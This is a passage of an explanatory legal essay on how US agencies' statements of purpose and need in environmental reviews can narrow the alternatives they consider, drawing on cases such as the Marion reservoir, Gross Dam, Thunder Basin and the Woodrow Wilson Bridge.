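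Suppose the county in the Mill Road example has a second problem. Heavy trucks cannot reach a factory at Mill Road on the east bank because the riverside road leading to it is too weak. Engineers find six solutions: the four-lane bridge, the two-lane bridge or the tunnel at Mill Road, a stronger riverside road, a railway siding, and a landing for barges. Only the first three are also among the twelve ways to relieve the rush-hour traffic, so a single project that solves both problems must be one of them. The lane count and budget in the county's first draft rule out the two-lane bridge and the tunnel, which again leaves only the county's four-lane bridge.

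Without the one-project rule, the county could pair any of the nine other traffic measures with any of the three other ways to serve the factory, giving 27 pairs. In general, if *m* options meet the first need, *n* meet the second and *k* meet both, the rule leaves *k* options and excludes (*m* − *k*) × (*n* − *k*) pairs. Many of the 27 pairs would cost too much or do too little, but a toll on the old bridge and a stronger riverside road might solve both problems cheaply, without any building in the river.

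The rule that one project must meet both needs is easy to miss, because the drafter may not have written it down and the county can prove each need, one with traffic counts and the other with the road's weight limit. An objector who asks for evidence will get plenty of it, but none of it will show that the same project has to meet both needs.

### Marion's single lake

*Simmons*, the 1997 decision that set out the order of questions for an EIS, was about a rule of this kind. Since the 1920s, the city of Marion in southern Illinois had taken most of its water from Marion City Lake, which could supply 1.1 million gallons a day. The city needed another 600,000 gallons a day and got them from a source that nobody identified to the court. The lake's water was so poor that it needed expensive chemical treatment.

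The neighbouring Lake of Egypt Water District, with 15,000 rural customers in six counties, also wanted more water. It drew its water from the Lake of Egypt, another reservoir of marginal quality. An electricity co-operative owned that lake and limited how much water it sold the district.

In 1989 Marion proposed to solve both problems by damming Sugar Creek, about seven miles to the southeast. The new lake would be nearly four miles long and half a mile wide and would yield 8.9 million gallons a day, more than five times what Marion was using. The city would pipe in the water and sell some of it to the district.

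The Army Corps of Engineers first wrote only an environmental assessment, and in 1991 it concluded that the dam would have no significant effect. Yet the lake would flood 1.5 square miles of wetlands, woods and farms along a stream the Corps called one of the last free-flowing ones in the region. Landowners and the Sierra Club sued.

Judge Foreman, the first trial judge, ruled for them. Bald eagles and two protected species of bat would lose habitat, and the Corps expected a lamprey and a crayfish to be "extirpated" from the creek. Every state and federal agency with environmental expertise had asked for at least an EIS. Foreman also noticed that the Corps had dismissed some alternatives because they would supply Marion and the district from separate sources, without explaining why the two needed to share a source. He wrote that "there is no evidence that only Marion can supply" the district.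 He cancelled the permit and told the Corps not to issue another until it had completed an EIS.

The Corps then wrote an EIS on the same assumption. It held a public hearing in December 1994, received over a thousand written comments and published the final version in July 1995. It later learned that it had wrongly treated Rend Lake, an existing reservoir, as unavailable, so it added a supplement. It issued the permit again on July 29, 1996. A second trial judge upheld the permit, and the landowners appealed, arguing only that the EIS had left out alternatives.

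The best of these was to connect Marion to an existing pipeline, as the landowners suggested. The pipeline carried water from Rend Lake and was seven miles from Marion's treatment plant, while the site of Sugar Creek Lake was twelve miles from the plant. The Corps had looked at Rend Lake as a source for both Marion and the district. Because it considered only single sources, it never asked whether Rend Lake could supply Marion while the district got its water elsewhere.

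### The answer to "the applicant wanted one lake"

The Corps's main defence was that Marion had asked for a single reservoir and would build it, so the Corps had to accept Marion's definition of the purpose. The Seventh Circuit called this "a losing position". It relied on the "general goal" rule from its decision on Fornell's coal dock, and on Judge Buckley's call for skepticism in the Toledo case. The general goal was to supply water to Marion and the district, and a single reservoir was one way to do that.

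The court added a more modest argument in a footnote, based on the Corps's own regulations, which required the agency to use independent judgment and to define the purpose from both the applicant's and the public's perspective. This is the safest ground for the decision, because Judge Thomas's objection to the "general goal" rule would not have excused the Corps from following its own regulations.

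As a fallback, the Corps argued that the two users were neighbours with the same problem, so a shared source was the obvious answer. The court thought this "maybe, even probably" right, but nobody could know without checking, which the Corps had not done. Marion defended the EIS by arguing that the Corps had considered separate sources. The judges found only bare statements that two projects would cost more than one, with no proposals or figures.

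Marion had also signed a contract to supply the district if it succeeded in damming the creek. The court refused to let that contract limit the alternatives, since it depended on meeting environmental requirements that themselves called for a study of alternatives. If a contract could join two needs, any applicant with a cooperative neighbour could create a joint purpose by signing one.

The opinion is less convincing about how bad an idea must be before an agency can ignore it. The court wrote that separate supplies would have to be "absurd" to justify not examining them at all. Many ideas are poor but not absurd, and an agency that had to examine them all would face the endless list that worried the Supreme Court in *Vermont Yankee*. The landowners did not need such a strict test, because they had named a specific pipe at a specific distance, and an engineer could have priced the connection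 in a few weeks.

The Corps had never written that the purpose was to find a single source. The trial judge had to "fill in the blanks" and attribute that purpose to it, much as Thomas had done for the FAA in Toledo. The assumption was visible only in the options the Corps left out, which is probably why a thousand comments did not change it.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the permit eight years after Marion applied. It regretted the delay and thought Marion would probably have had its extra water by then, from one source or another, if someone had settled the single-source question early.

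### A resort in one piece

Corps headquarters told its staff how to handle joined needs the year Marion applied. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Permit Elevation, Plantation Landing Resort, Inc* (1989) concerned a developer's plan to build a resort in wetlands at Grand Isle, Louisiana, with 339 condominiums, 398 townhouses, a motel, a restaurant, a café, a bar, two shops and a marina.

Under the Clean Water Act, the Corps may not let anyone fill a wetland if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem. An alternative is practicable if it is available and can be done, considering cost, technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes". A purpose that excludes the less harmful alternatives can therefore allow the Corps to issue a permit it would otherwise have to deny.

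The Corps's New Orleans district office had accepted that the purpose was to build a "contiguous, fully-integrated waterfront resort complex". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sent the office other designs and sites. The district's own study found that other sites seemed to exist for each part of the resort, but not for the whole resort in one piece. It reported that the developer did not want to split the project because he owned the land and hoped to profit from it.

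Headquarters rejected this reasoning. It treated whether all the parts had to be built, and built together, for the project to be viable as a question of fact. The developer's opinion counted as evidence, but the Corps had to decide for itself and record its reasons. It might find that some parts could be made smaller, built elsewhere, or left out.

The Corps had already done this in New Jersey, where the Hartz Mountain Development Corporation wanted to build a shopping centre, an office park and a warehouse complex on one site and argued that the three were inseparable. The Corps treated them as three separate activities, and a federal court approved this approach in 1983.

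Joining the parts of the Louisiana resort also led the district to treat all of it as dependent on water. Clean Water Act rules presume that a project has alternatives outside wetlands unless its basic purpose requires a wetland site. The district reasoned that the rest of the resort was "integrated" with the marina, although a bar, unlike a marina, does not need to be by the water. Headquarters pointed out that, by that reasoning, a developer could get almost anything past the rule by adding a marina or calling a motel a "waterfront motel".

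The guidance still let the Corps consider what an applicant wants. In one earlier case, a company planned to clear wetland to grow soybeans. The Corps could define the purpose as increasing the company's own production, without having to ask whether the United States already had enough soybeans. But any affordable dry farmland the company could buy or rent was a practicable alternative. The Corps can therefore accept an applicant's private goal without letting the applicant decide which features of its plan are essential to that goal.

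Headquarters wrote this guidance for the Clean Water Act, but its question also applies to the Marion EIS. If Marion could afford a dam only with the district's payments, the dam would depend on the district, but Marion's water supply might not.

### One dam for Denver's two problems

Joined needs are harder to judge when they belong to one organisation. Denver Water, the city's water utility, has two systems with no permanent link between them. The southern system serves 90% of its customers and the northern one serves the rest. In 2002 consultants forecast that demand would exceed the utility's supply by 2016. In January 2003 Denver Water asked the Corps about a permit to raise Gross Dam, which is part of the northern system and about thirty-five miles northwest of the city.

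The project would triple the size of the reservoir, flood about 400 acres of mostly forested land and destroy more than 500,000 trees. The extra water would come largely from rivers on the far side of the Rocky Mountains, through an existing tunnel.

According to Arguello's *Order on Petition for Review of Agency Action* (2024), the trial judge's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, Denver Water described two different problems from the start. One was a shortage of water. The other was the imbalance between its systems, which left most of the city exposed if something went wrong in the south. In September 2003 the Corps divided these into four needs:

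- reliability, because the Moffat treatment plant in the north might run out of water in a severe drought
- vulnerability, because 90% of the utility's reservoir storage and 80% of its supply depended on the southern system
- flexibility to cope with burst pipes, maintenance and similar disruptions
- 18,000 acre-feet a year of new water that would be available even in a drought (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons)

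Environmental groups asked the Corps to consider the problems separately. One group, Colorado Trout Unlimited, pointed to a proposed pipeline called Conduit X, which would connect the two systems. The EPA, which wrote the wetland rules the Corps was applying, also warned that treating the needs as one would hide alternatives that could meet them independently. In December 2003 the Corps decided that the project should meet all four needs.

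By the draft EIS of October 2009, a single sentence stated the purpose as developing 18,000 acre-feet a year of new, dependable water and delivering it to the Moffat plant and to upstream customers who take untreated water. A pipeline from the south would not meet this purpose alone because it adds no new water. A new supply for the southern system would not reach Moffat by itself, but combining it with the pipeline might meet both requirements.

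### From 303 options to five

The Corps began with 303 options and reduced them in stages.

| Stage | What the Corps did | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Listed possible options | 303 |
| 1A | Removed those that could not meet the purpose or had another "fatal flaw" | 42 |
| 1B | Combined water sources, storage, and pipes or tunnels into whole projects | 34 |
| 1C | Removed those above a relative cost limit | 14 |
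| 2 | Compared environmental harm and removed more | 5 |

All five surviving alternatives enlarged Gross Reservoir. The Corps preferred the largest version, which would add 72,000 acre-feet of storage. The other four combined a smaller enlargement with another measure, such as a different storage method or water rights bought from farmers. So the Corps was willing to study combinations of measures, as long as each one included the dam.

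The first stage used sixteen criteria. Three of them, taken directly from the purpose, required an option to provide new water, supply the northern system and be ready by 2016. Those three removed 37 options. Another 94 failed because they could not store enough water, and 58 because they needed a new dam on a major waterway.

Thirty-seven is only about a seventh of the 261 options removed at that stage, which suggests that the joined purpose did less damage than its critics thought. But as at Mill Road, this count depends on which criterion is counted as the reason for removal when an option fails several. How much storage an option needed also depended partly on how much water the purpose required.

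The order of the stages may have mattered more than their number. The Corps removed options first and combined the remaining ones afterward, so it could drop a measure that solved only half the problem before anyone tried pairing it with one that solved the other half. To give such pairs a fair chance, an agency has to combine measures first and then test each combination against the full list of needs.

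The weakest criterion was the deadline, which required the water to be available by 2016. The EPA objected that an applicant's timetable should not rule out alternatives. By the final EIS, in April 2014, Denver Water's own efforts had delayed the expected shortage until 2022, but the Corps kept its earlier screening. It issued the permit in 2017, and Denver Water finished the dam in 2026, about ten years after the deadline that the Corps had used to exclude other options.

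The EPA had also invited the Corps to defend its claim that the four needs belonged together. The Corps answered that it had independently confirmed the need for 18,000 acre-feet a year in the northern system. It relied on two memoranda by Denver Water and three reports by a consulting firm, Harvey Economics, which had reviewed the data behind the demand forecast. But even a sound forecast of a water shortage in Denver would not establish that the project to fix it must also fix the imbalance. Arguello found that the Corps never supplied the additional reasons the EPA had asked for.

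### The ruling and the reversal

Six environmental groups challenged the permit in 2018. The parties then spent years litigating which court should hear the case. A trial court dismissed it in March 2021. An appeals court revived it in September 2022, and Denver Water continued building.

On October 16, 2024, Arguello ruled that the Corps had broken both NEPA and the Clean Water Act. She traced the case to the purpose statement, which in her view had relieved the Corps of the duty to discuss alternatives to a bigger dam. The Corps had merged "two conceptually distinct project purposes". At the hearing, the government's lawyer had described the permit as a solution to "two general problems", the shortage and the reliance on the south. Arguello's ruling also rested on faults she found in how the Corps had handled costs and climate change.

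The error did more harm under the Clean Water Act than under NEPA. The Clean Water Act's rules presume that an alternative that puts no fill in wetlands is less harmful, and the Corps has to show clearly that no less harmful alternative is practicable. The Corps avoided having to show this by defining the purpose so that such alternatives could not qualify.

The Corps had tried to justify its wording by distinguishing a project's "overall" purpose from its "basic" purpose, since both phrases appear in the rules. The EPA replied that they mean the same thing. Its reading deserved some weight because it had written the rules, and Corps headquarters had also insisted in its 1989 guidance on using the basic purpose to decide which alternatives are practicable.

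In April 2025 Arguello cancelled the permit, temporarily stopped work on the dam and permanently barred Denver Water from enlarging the reservoir. According to *Save the Colorado v. Semonite* (2025), a summary by the legal publisher ELR, the Corps would have to redefine the purpose and consider alternatives it had eliminated without analysis. The court later let Denver Water finish the dam but not fill it.

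A fresh comparison at that point would have been badly skewed toward the dam. Denver Water had already spent most of the money for it, so the remaining cost was small, while the utility would have had to pay in full for a pipeline or a new supply elsewhere. Most of the half a million trees were also already lost. Marion's opponents had won before anyone built a dam, when a study of alternatives could still change the outcome.

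In *Save the Colorado v. Graham*, decided on September 15, 2026, the Tenth Circuit reversed Arguello's decision. The three judges held that the Corps "may include a project's multiple related purposes" when it defines the purpose, and they upheld its treatment of costs and climate change. By then the dam stood 131 feet higher, at a cost of about $600 million, and the reservoir was ready to hold an additional 77,000 acre-feet.

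Denver Water had argued that the court had nothing left to decide because construction was finished. The judges disagreed because a new review could still have remedied some of the harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*. They then ruled against the environmental groups on the merits, under a standard that gives agencies particular latitude in NEPA cases. The Supreme Court had told judges to defer more to agencies in *Seven County* in May 2025, seven months after Arguello's ruling on the permit.

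The judges sent the case back with instructions to enter judgment against the groups, and the Climate Litigation Database lists no later filing in the appeal. Environmental groups responded that finding the project legal did not make it right (Booth and Lenz 2026, *Denver Water can finish and fill Gross Reservoir, US appeals court rules*).

### Related needs and dependent needs

The Tenth Circuit's holding contradicts *Simmons* less directly than the results suggest. The Seventh Circuit accepted that the goal was to supply both Marion and the water district, but objected to the assumption that both had to get their water from one source. An agency can include several related purposes, as the Tenth Circuit allowed, and still consider meeting them by separate means.

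In practice, though, the Tenth Circuit upheld an EIS in which every alternative studied in detail, except no action, enlarged the same reservoir. "Related" is also a weak test for joining needs. Marion and the water district were neighbours, were both short of water and had a contract, so their needs could be called related, yet the Corps lost in 1997.

A better test is whether meeting one need changes what would meet the other. Denver Water then had a much stronger case for joining its needs than Marion did. Adding all its new water to the southern system would have relieved the shortage but made the city even more dependent on the south. Marion could have connected to Rend Lake without making the water district's problem worse, except perhaps by depriving the district of a seller.

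Conduit X, a pipeline from the south, could keep the northern plant supplied in a dry year, but it would carry no water if a disaster shut down the southern system. To prepare for that, Denver Water needed to store more water in the north, which a larger Gross Reservoir would allow.

The same 18,000 acre-feet could both ease the shortage and keep the Moffat plant ready for an emergency. The plant normally closes from mid-October to April, and restarting it can take up to a week. It needs at least 90 acre-feet a day to stay open, so 18,000 acre-feet would keep it running for 200 days at that rate, or roughly a whole winter. This is rough arithmetic, since the plant would not necessarily use the new water this way, but it is the kind of reason the EPA had asked for.

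This dependence does show that an agency has to judge Denver's water system as a whole and reject any solution to the shortage that worsens the imbalance. But the Corps went further and concluded that one project had to solve both problems, which doesn't follow. Denver Water might have built a smaller amount of storage in the north for emergencies and found the rest of its water by other means. That plan might have been worse than the dam, but the Corps could have tested it by listing the needs separately and accepting any combination of measures that met them all.

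Some needs depend on each other more strongly than this. A drawbridge needs both a span for cars and an opening for ships, and nobody could sensibly build the two in different places. In a case like that, the need itself includes having a single project, and the agency can explain why in a sentence. At Marion, the Corps could not explain why even after a judge had pointed out the gap. At Grand Isle, the district explained that the developer owned the land.

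Cost is the most common reason for joining needs, and often a good one. One dam may be cheaper than a pipeline and a separate supply, and one review is certainly cheaper than two. But the agency should weigh that saving against the harm the joint project does, and it can do so only if it compares the project with the separate measures. Many people would choose two projects that left the creek alone if they cost 5% more than Sugar Creek Lake, but most would choose the lake if the two cost three times as much. Marion's EIS gave no figures to show which case was closer to the truth.

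## When the need names the method, or sets a threshold only one option passes

An agency can exclude rival options with just one need. It can describe the need as a lack of the thing it wants to build. If the county wrote that the valley "needs a bridge at Mill Road", no other solution to the rush-hour traffic would meet the need, even if it worked better. Or the agency can leave the method open and set a number, a date or a technical standard that only its favoured option meets, as the county did when it asked for four lanes.

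A reader can usually spot a method described as a need by asking what it is for. If the stated need is a new bridge, the answer might be to reduce delay at the river, which is closer to the real need. Thresholds are harder to judge, because a need with no measure of success is too vague to use, and a strict number may be the right one.

### A crossing at 11400 South

The Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002) concerned a road called 11400 South in the southern suburbs of Salt Lake City. Utah and three cities wanted to widen the road, extend it over the Jordan River on a new bridge and add an interchange with the interstate. Part of it would be a five-lane highway through a park that had no road, and planners expected it to carry at least 34,000 cars a day by 2020. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) approved the project after an environmental assessment that seriously considered only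 two options, building the project and taking no action.

Residents asked a trial judge to stop the work. They wanted the agency to consider adding capacity at other crossings. The judge read the project's purpose as including another river crossing and concluded that any option without one was "per se unfeasible and imprudent".

The Tenth Circuit read the same document differently. The assessment listed five purposes: to keep the interstate flowing, improve 11400 South as a travel corridor, improve access to local properties, help carry east-west traffic across the southern end of the valley, and fix a congested intersection. The court accepted that these called for more capacity across the river, but not that it had to be at 11400 South. A traffic report in the record showed that wider crossings at 10600 South and 12300 South and a new one at 9800 South would also bring substantial benefits.

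The court was a little generous to the drafters. Two of the five purposes mention 11400 South by name, and an official who took them literally could reject widening 12300 South because it wouldn't change 11400 South itself. But traffic that crosses elsewhere also reduces congestion on 11400 South, so the court's reading fits what the planners were presumably trying to achieve.

The judges added that a purpose requiring the crossing at 11400 South would violate NEPA, given the broader aim of improving traffic in the area. This remark concerned a hypothetical statement, because they had just decided that the actual one did not require that crossing. The same court cited the remark as a holding in 2024.

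The FHWA also rejected public transport, better traffic management and wider roads elsewhere because none would meet the purpose alone, and it never considered them together. The judges called this one of the "most egregious" faults in the assessment. At Gross Dam, the Corps similarly removed partial solutions before combining the remaining options.

But *Davis* was an easier case than its language suggests. An engineering firm had drafted the assessment under a contract with one of the cities, and the contract required a signed finding of no significant impact by February 25, 2000. The court said this prejudgment reduced the deference it owed the agency. A law firm helping with the review had also warned that the thin treatment of alternatives created a litigation risk, but the FHWA left it unchanged.

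### Lethal control at Thunder Basin

Thunder Basin National Grassland in northeastern Wyoming includes 553,000 acres of federal land, mixed with state and private land. Its black-tailed prairie dogs compete with livestock and spread onto neighbouring ranches. They are also food for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species that shelters in their burrows. Wyoming classifies the prairie dog as both an "agricultural pest" and a species of "greatest conservation need".

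Since 1981 the Forest Service had planned to keep enough prairie dogs on the grassland for ferrets to return, but none had yet. In 2017 the prairie dog colonies covered a record 75,000 acres, well above the goal of 33,000. Plague then cut them to about 1,100 acres by the middle of 2018. The Forest Service decided to rewrite its plan, and the new plan led to the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Western Watersheds Project v. Vilsack* (2024).

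In the EIS, the Forest Service gave the new plan five purposes:

- to have a wider choice of responses to changing conditions
- to limit the spread of prairie dogs onto land outside federal ownership
- to reduce conflicts between prairie dogs and livestock
- to continue conserving species at risk
- to keep conditions that would not rule out bringing back the ferret

It then listed three needs: to revise the rules for the area set aside for ferrets, to redraw that area's boundaries, and to "increase the availability of lethal prairie dog control tools", chiefly poison and shooting.

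| Alternative | Target for prairie dog colonies (acres) | More lethal control |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 33,000 | no |
| Proposed action | 10,000 | yes |
| Grassland-wide | 10,000–15,000 | yes |
| Prairie dog emphasis | 27,000 | yes |
| Preferred alternative | 10,000 | yes |

The Forest Service chose the preferred alternative, under which the target could fall to 7,500 acres in some circumstances. It had rejected a proposal for 20,495 to 47,931 acres of colonies as ferret habitat, saying that a higher target would not meet the purpose and need. It had also refused to study a ban on grazing, which it considered outside the plan's scope.

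Three conservation groups sued, lost in the trial court, and won on appeal by two votes to one on October 28, 2024. Everyone agreed that the five purposes were broad enough. The majority held that the statement was still too narrow, because the need for more lethal control limited the agency to plans that expanded poisoning and shooting, even though the purposes alone would have allowed others.

The Forest Service pointed out that its four action alternatives differed in acreage, boundaries and treatment of plague. The majority answered that all four still expanded lethal control. It also found that none raised the acreage target or limited grazing, even though conserving species at risk was one of the plan's purposes.

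The agency might have won if it had shown that only lethal methods would work. It had said that the other methods were costly and inefficient, and that local people resisted them. But the majority found that the agency had not tried moving prairie dogs since 2011 and had relied on other people's studies of vegetation barriers. It had also "elected not to use plague mitigation tools" during the outbreak it cited as proof that the old plan was too inflexible. Because the agency wasn't using those tools, the outbreak was poor evidence that they fail.

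The Forest Service also had not explained why it was no longer worried about the combined threats to prairie dogs. In 2013 and 2015 it had concluded that poisoning, plague and other dangers could together wipe out populations. In 2020 it analysed the dangers one by one and asserted that the animals would survive all of them combined. The majority treated this as a separate violation of NEPA, but acknowledged that the agency might have had a good scientific reason for changing its mind.

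Judge Tymkovich dissented. The old plan called for a review once prairie dog colonies passed 35,000 acres, and they had covered more than twice that before the plague killed 99% of the animals. In his view, the Forest Service had learned from experience that it needed more ways to kill prairie dogs, and it could legitimately base a plan on that need. He thought large colonies caused the trouble and a higher target would make it worse. He also considered grazing a poor example of a missing alternative because the agency could adjust it at any time without amending the plan.

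He was right that an agency can use what it already knows when it drafts a purpose. But his main evidence was a guess that smaller colonies would suffer less from plague. The Forest Service had written in the EIS that no scientific literature or monitoring data yet supported that idea.

Tymkovich also argued that the EIS did cover a future without more lethal control, in its no-action alternative. It did, but that alternative kept the old plan, with all the faults that had prompted the review. The analysis of it didn't show whether a better plan could work without extra poison, perhaps with plague treatment and barriers along the ranch boundaries.

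The Forest Service could have avoided most of this with a small edit. Its third need called for lethal tools "to improve responsiveness" to encroachment, disturbance and disease. If it had stated the need only as improving responsiveness to those problems, more poison would have been one of several options, and the agency could still have chosen it after comparing them.

The decision is not binding precedent, although lawyers may cite it for its persuasive value. The panel let the trial court decide what should happen to the plan, and did not rule on whether the Forest Service had violated its duties to the ferret under the Endangered Species Act.

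### Why a gas pipeline and a railway survived

Both sides in the prairie dog case relied on *Fuel Safe Washington v. FERC* (Tenth Circuit, 2004), which had approved a purpose that named a particular fuel. A company wanted to build a gas pipeline across the northwest corner of Washington state and under the sea to Vancouver Island, Canada. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such pipelines, described the purpose as transporting gas to meet growing demand on the island, and in particular to supply two new power stations. Opponents argued that the island's real need was for electricity, which it could get in other ways.

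Several people had suggested replacing or upgrading the undersea cables that brought power from the mainland. FERC answered that a cable does not transport gas, so it could consider one only as part of the no-action alternative. That answer is circular, and if FERC had stopped there, the case would look much like Thunder Basin. But in its no-action analysis, FERC also calculated that generating power on the mainland and renewing the cables would cost about 100 million Canadian dollars more than building the pipeline and generating power on the island, and it noted that no company had offered to do so. It also considered other fuels, clean coal, solar, wind, small hydroelectric plants and wave power, and explained why it thought each was unworkable.

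The court upheld the purpose, reasoning that FERC was responding to a private company's application, could give the company's goals substantial weight, and did not have to study purely hypothetical rivals.

Tymkovich took this to mean that discussing other options under the no-action alternative is enough. The majority in 2024 took it to mean that the agency must give an adequate reason for rejecting those options, though the reason can appear anywhere in the document. The majority's reading makes better sense of the case, because the price of the cable gave opponents a figure to dispute. A no-action alternative alone gives them nothing to dispute, since every EIS has one.

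The EPA complained that FERC's draft EIS seemed designed to justify eliminating alternatives instead of exploring them. After FERC expanded the discussion, the EPA still saw no "sufficient or compelling reasons" for eliminating the ones FERC had dropped. FERC replied that the EPA accepted the need for a pipeline and merely preferred to expand an existing one. The court held that an agency has to respond to such criticism but does not have to agree with it. Even so, because FERC never treated the cable as a separate alternative, readers learned its extra cost but did not get a full account of the environmental harm it might avoid.

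The Ninth Circuit's *HonoluluTraffic.com v. Federal Transit Administration* (2014) concerned a 20-mile, $5 billion railway between West Oahu and downtown Honolulu, according to the law firm Nossaman's article *$5 Billion Honolulu Rail Transit Project Gets Green Light*. The first of the project's five purposes was "to provide high-capacity rapid transit" along a congested corridor, and the second was to offer faster and more reliable service than buses in ordinary traffic. The others were to serve poorer and older residents, to serve fast-growing areas, and to add transit capacity and links as an alternative to driving. The court found this statement of purpose broad enough not to exclude every alternative, according to a summary on the legal publishing site JD Supra.

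"High-capacity rapid transit" comes close to naming a railway, but it still describes a service, which buses on their own road could in principle provide. The comparison with buses in mixed traffic rules out only buses that have to share lanes with cars.

More importantly, an earlier study had already compared a railway with better management of the existing transport system and with an elevated road for express buses and carpools, according to a trial-court order published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2012). The Honolulu City Council chose rail after that study. The federal agency then invited comment on five transit technologies, including light rail and rapid rail. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the appeal ruling, a federal agency may leave out alternatives that an earlier state-level study rejected if it gave guidance on that study and evaluated it independently,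 and if the public had a chance to comment.

This rule is sensible because it avoids repeating a good study. But the earlier study had concluded that the railway was the only option that met the project's purpose and need. If the wording of the purpose and need already favored rail, an EIS that relied on the study would have the same bias.

### The bridge that had to have twelve lanes

The Woodrow Wilson Bridge carries the Washington Beltway over the Potomac at Alexandria, Virginia. It opened in 1961 with six lanes, designed for 75,000 vehicles a day. By the late 1990s it carried 160,000. Its accident rate was nearly double that of similar roads in the region, and engineers expected it to become structurally unsound by 2004.

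People disagreed about how wide the new bridge should be, but nobody seriously disputed that the region needed one. In 1990 the FHWA asked for designs with at least fourteen lanes. Its first draft EIS, in 1991, compared only designs with twelve or more, and the public disliked them. The agency formed a committee of local officials, considered over 350 proposals, and in 1997 published a final EIS with a no-build option and seven possible crossings. The crossings included bridges and tunnels of various designs, all with twelve lanes.

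The FHWA had ruled out a ten-lane bridge because it would not meet 2020 traffic needs. The agency's own study gave ten lanes a capacity of 295,000 vehicles a day, and the highest forecast for 2020 was 300,000. In *City of Alexandria, Va. v. Slater* (1999), Judge Sporkin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that it was unreasonable to reject every ten-lane design over a shortfall of about 2%. Elsewhere in his opinion he gave the 2020 forecast as around 275,000, which ten lanes could have carried.

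He was also troubled that the FHWA had described the bridge as having twelve lanes for NEPA but ten for the Clean Air Act, under which the agency had to show that the project would not worsen the region's air. "It cannot be both," he wrote. The FHWA had used the lower number because the other two lanes would open later.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that December. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *City of Alexandria, Virginia v. Slater*, Judge Silberman thought Sporkin had used the wrong number. Using a figure for the whole day assumes that traffic flows evenly around the clock, but drivers care about how long it takes to cross at rush hour. On that measure, the opponents' ten-lane design could handle less than half as much traffic as the FHWA's bridge, with longer queues and more accidents. Silberman also saw no problem with the two inconsistent descriptions, because a project is assessed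 under the Clean Air Act as of its approval, while the agency had to look ahead to 2020 in the EIS.

Silberman was right about the measure, since a road can have spare capacity at three in the morning and be congested at eight. The date came from federal law, which required the FHWA to plan for traffic twenty years ahead. The "less than half" is harder to understand. Ten lanes are five-sixths of twelve, and the opinion does not explain how losing one lane in each direction could cut hourly capacity by more than half. The opponents had not seriously contested the studies, so the court had little reason to look into it.

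They had argued instead that even a partial solution deserved study. In a 1972 case about offshore oil leases, the D.C. Circuit had said that an agency should not disregard an alternative merely because it falls short of a complete solution. Silberman confined this to broad national problems that several agencies share. If the Interior Department leases less oil, another department may find the rest of the energy, but if the FHWA built too narrow a bridge, "no one else would step in". The FHWA had also looked for a rail service that might make up the difference and found none that was feasible. It had failed to check for such combinations in Utah.

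Tolling was another candidate. The agency's own air-quality analysis of the ten-lane bridge had assumed a toll of $1.00 or $1.50 each way, which would discourage some drivers from using it. That might have brought demand closer to what ten lanes could carry. Maryland and Virginia opposed tolls, so the option might have failed, but traffic forecasts still depend partly on policy. An agency that writes a forecast into the purpose as a fixed requirement excludes the options that would change the forecast.

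The environmental stakes may have been small. By the FHWA's count, ten lanes would have spared 1.6 acres of parkland and 12.9 acres of other natural resources along the whole route. If the stakes were small, the agency would probably still have chosen the wider bridge after a full comparison, and the threshold just saved it some work.

The opponents asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The U.S. Department of Justice urged the justices to decline in its brief, *Alexandria Hist. Restoration and Preservation Comm'n v. Federal Highway Admin* (2000), but conceded that the government could not have excluded a ten-lane bridge simply by defining its objective as a twelve-lane bridge. Doing so would "surely" have been the artificial narrowing that the Seventh Circuit condemned in the Marion reservoir case. The FHWA avoided this by specifying the traffic to be carried and using its studies to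 determine the number of lanes.

An opponent can respond to a traffic forecast by challenging the study, proposing a toll, or designing a ten-lane bridge that flows better, but can do nothing about a requirement for twelve lanes. Both can still produce the same list of alternatives, so an agency that has already settled on twelve lanes has an obvious reason to express its preference as a forecast.

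### A standard the chosen project has to meet too

One way to check a threshold is to see whether the agency applied it to its own choice. Sporkin mentioned that the traffic expected in 2020 would require up to eighteen lanes through the corridor. By that estimate, the twelve-lane bridge was also only a partial solution, yet the FHWA studied it in detail and did not do the same for a somewhat smaller bridge. The appeals court did not discuss this point.

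The Ninth Circuit dealt with an inconsistency of this kind in *Sovereign Iñupiat for a Living Arctic v. Bureau of Land Management* (2025). The oil company ConocoPhillips wanted to develop the Willow field in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. When the BLM chose which alternatives to study, it used a standard it called full field development and rejected options that would leave behind oil worth extracting. In 2023 it approved three drilling sites instead of the five the company had asked for. The court held that the BLM had acted arbitrarily because it never explained whether the smaller project met the standard or, if it did not, why the standard no longer mattered.

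The BLM could consistently have required full development, but then it should have explained how three sites achieved it. If it was instead willing to leave some oil in the ground to protect the Arctic, it should have compared other plans that did the same, including some that might have done less harm than the one it chose. The judges sent the decision back for an explanation but let the approval stand in the meantime, so the error had little effect on the agency.

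An outsider can apply this check without any expertise in oil or traffic, using only the reasons for rejecting the other options and a description of the chosen one. At Mill Road, for instance, a county that rejected the tunnel for exceeding $200 million could not then build a $230 million bridge without reconsidering that rejection. The check catches only careless drafters, though, because someone who sets the threshold with a favoured project in mind will make sure that project passes.

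### Needs, wants and who may choose them

Some critics object to how agencies use the word "need". In *Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, a book chapter adapted from a 2006 article, Steinhoff argued that many of the needs agencies declare are only conditions for getting something they want. Using the Toledo airport as an example, he argued that economic development is necessary for a city to prosper, but prosperity is a desire, and wanting it does not make the steps toward it genuine needs. He blamed treating desires as needs for eliminating alternatives that would meet the real need with little environmental harm, and he proposed a stricter test based on work by the philosophers David Braybrooke and Garrett Thomson.

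It is easy to present a method as a need because almost anything is necessary for some goal if the goal is specific enough. Poison is necessary for a plan that relies on poison, and a crossing at 11400 South is necessary for a continuous road along 11400 South. Asking what the goal is for, and then what that is for, usually leads to a broader goal that other options could also achieve.

But Steinhoff's distinction is hard to apply to ordinary public works. The Potomac crossing had to be safe and the old bridge was wearing out, so replacing it was a need by almost any definition. Shorter queues look more like a want, even if a very strong one, and fewer accidents fall somewhere in between. By this reasoning, the ten-lane bridge met the genuine need and belonged in the comparison, with the extra congestion counted against it. Many drivers would reply that avoiding an hour in traffic every day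 is a need too. A rule that made officials settle this question before listing alternatives might produce as much litigation as the current one.

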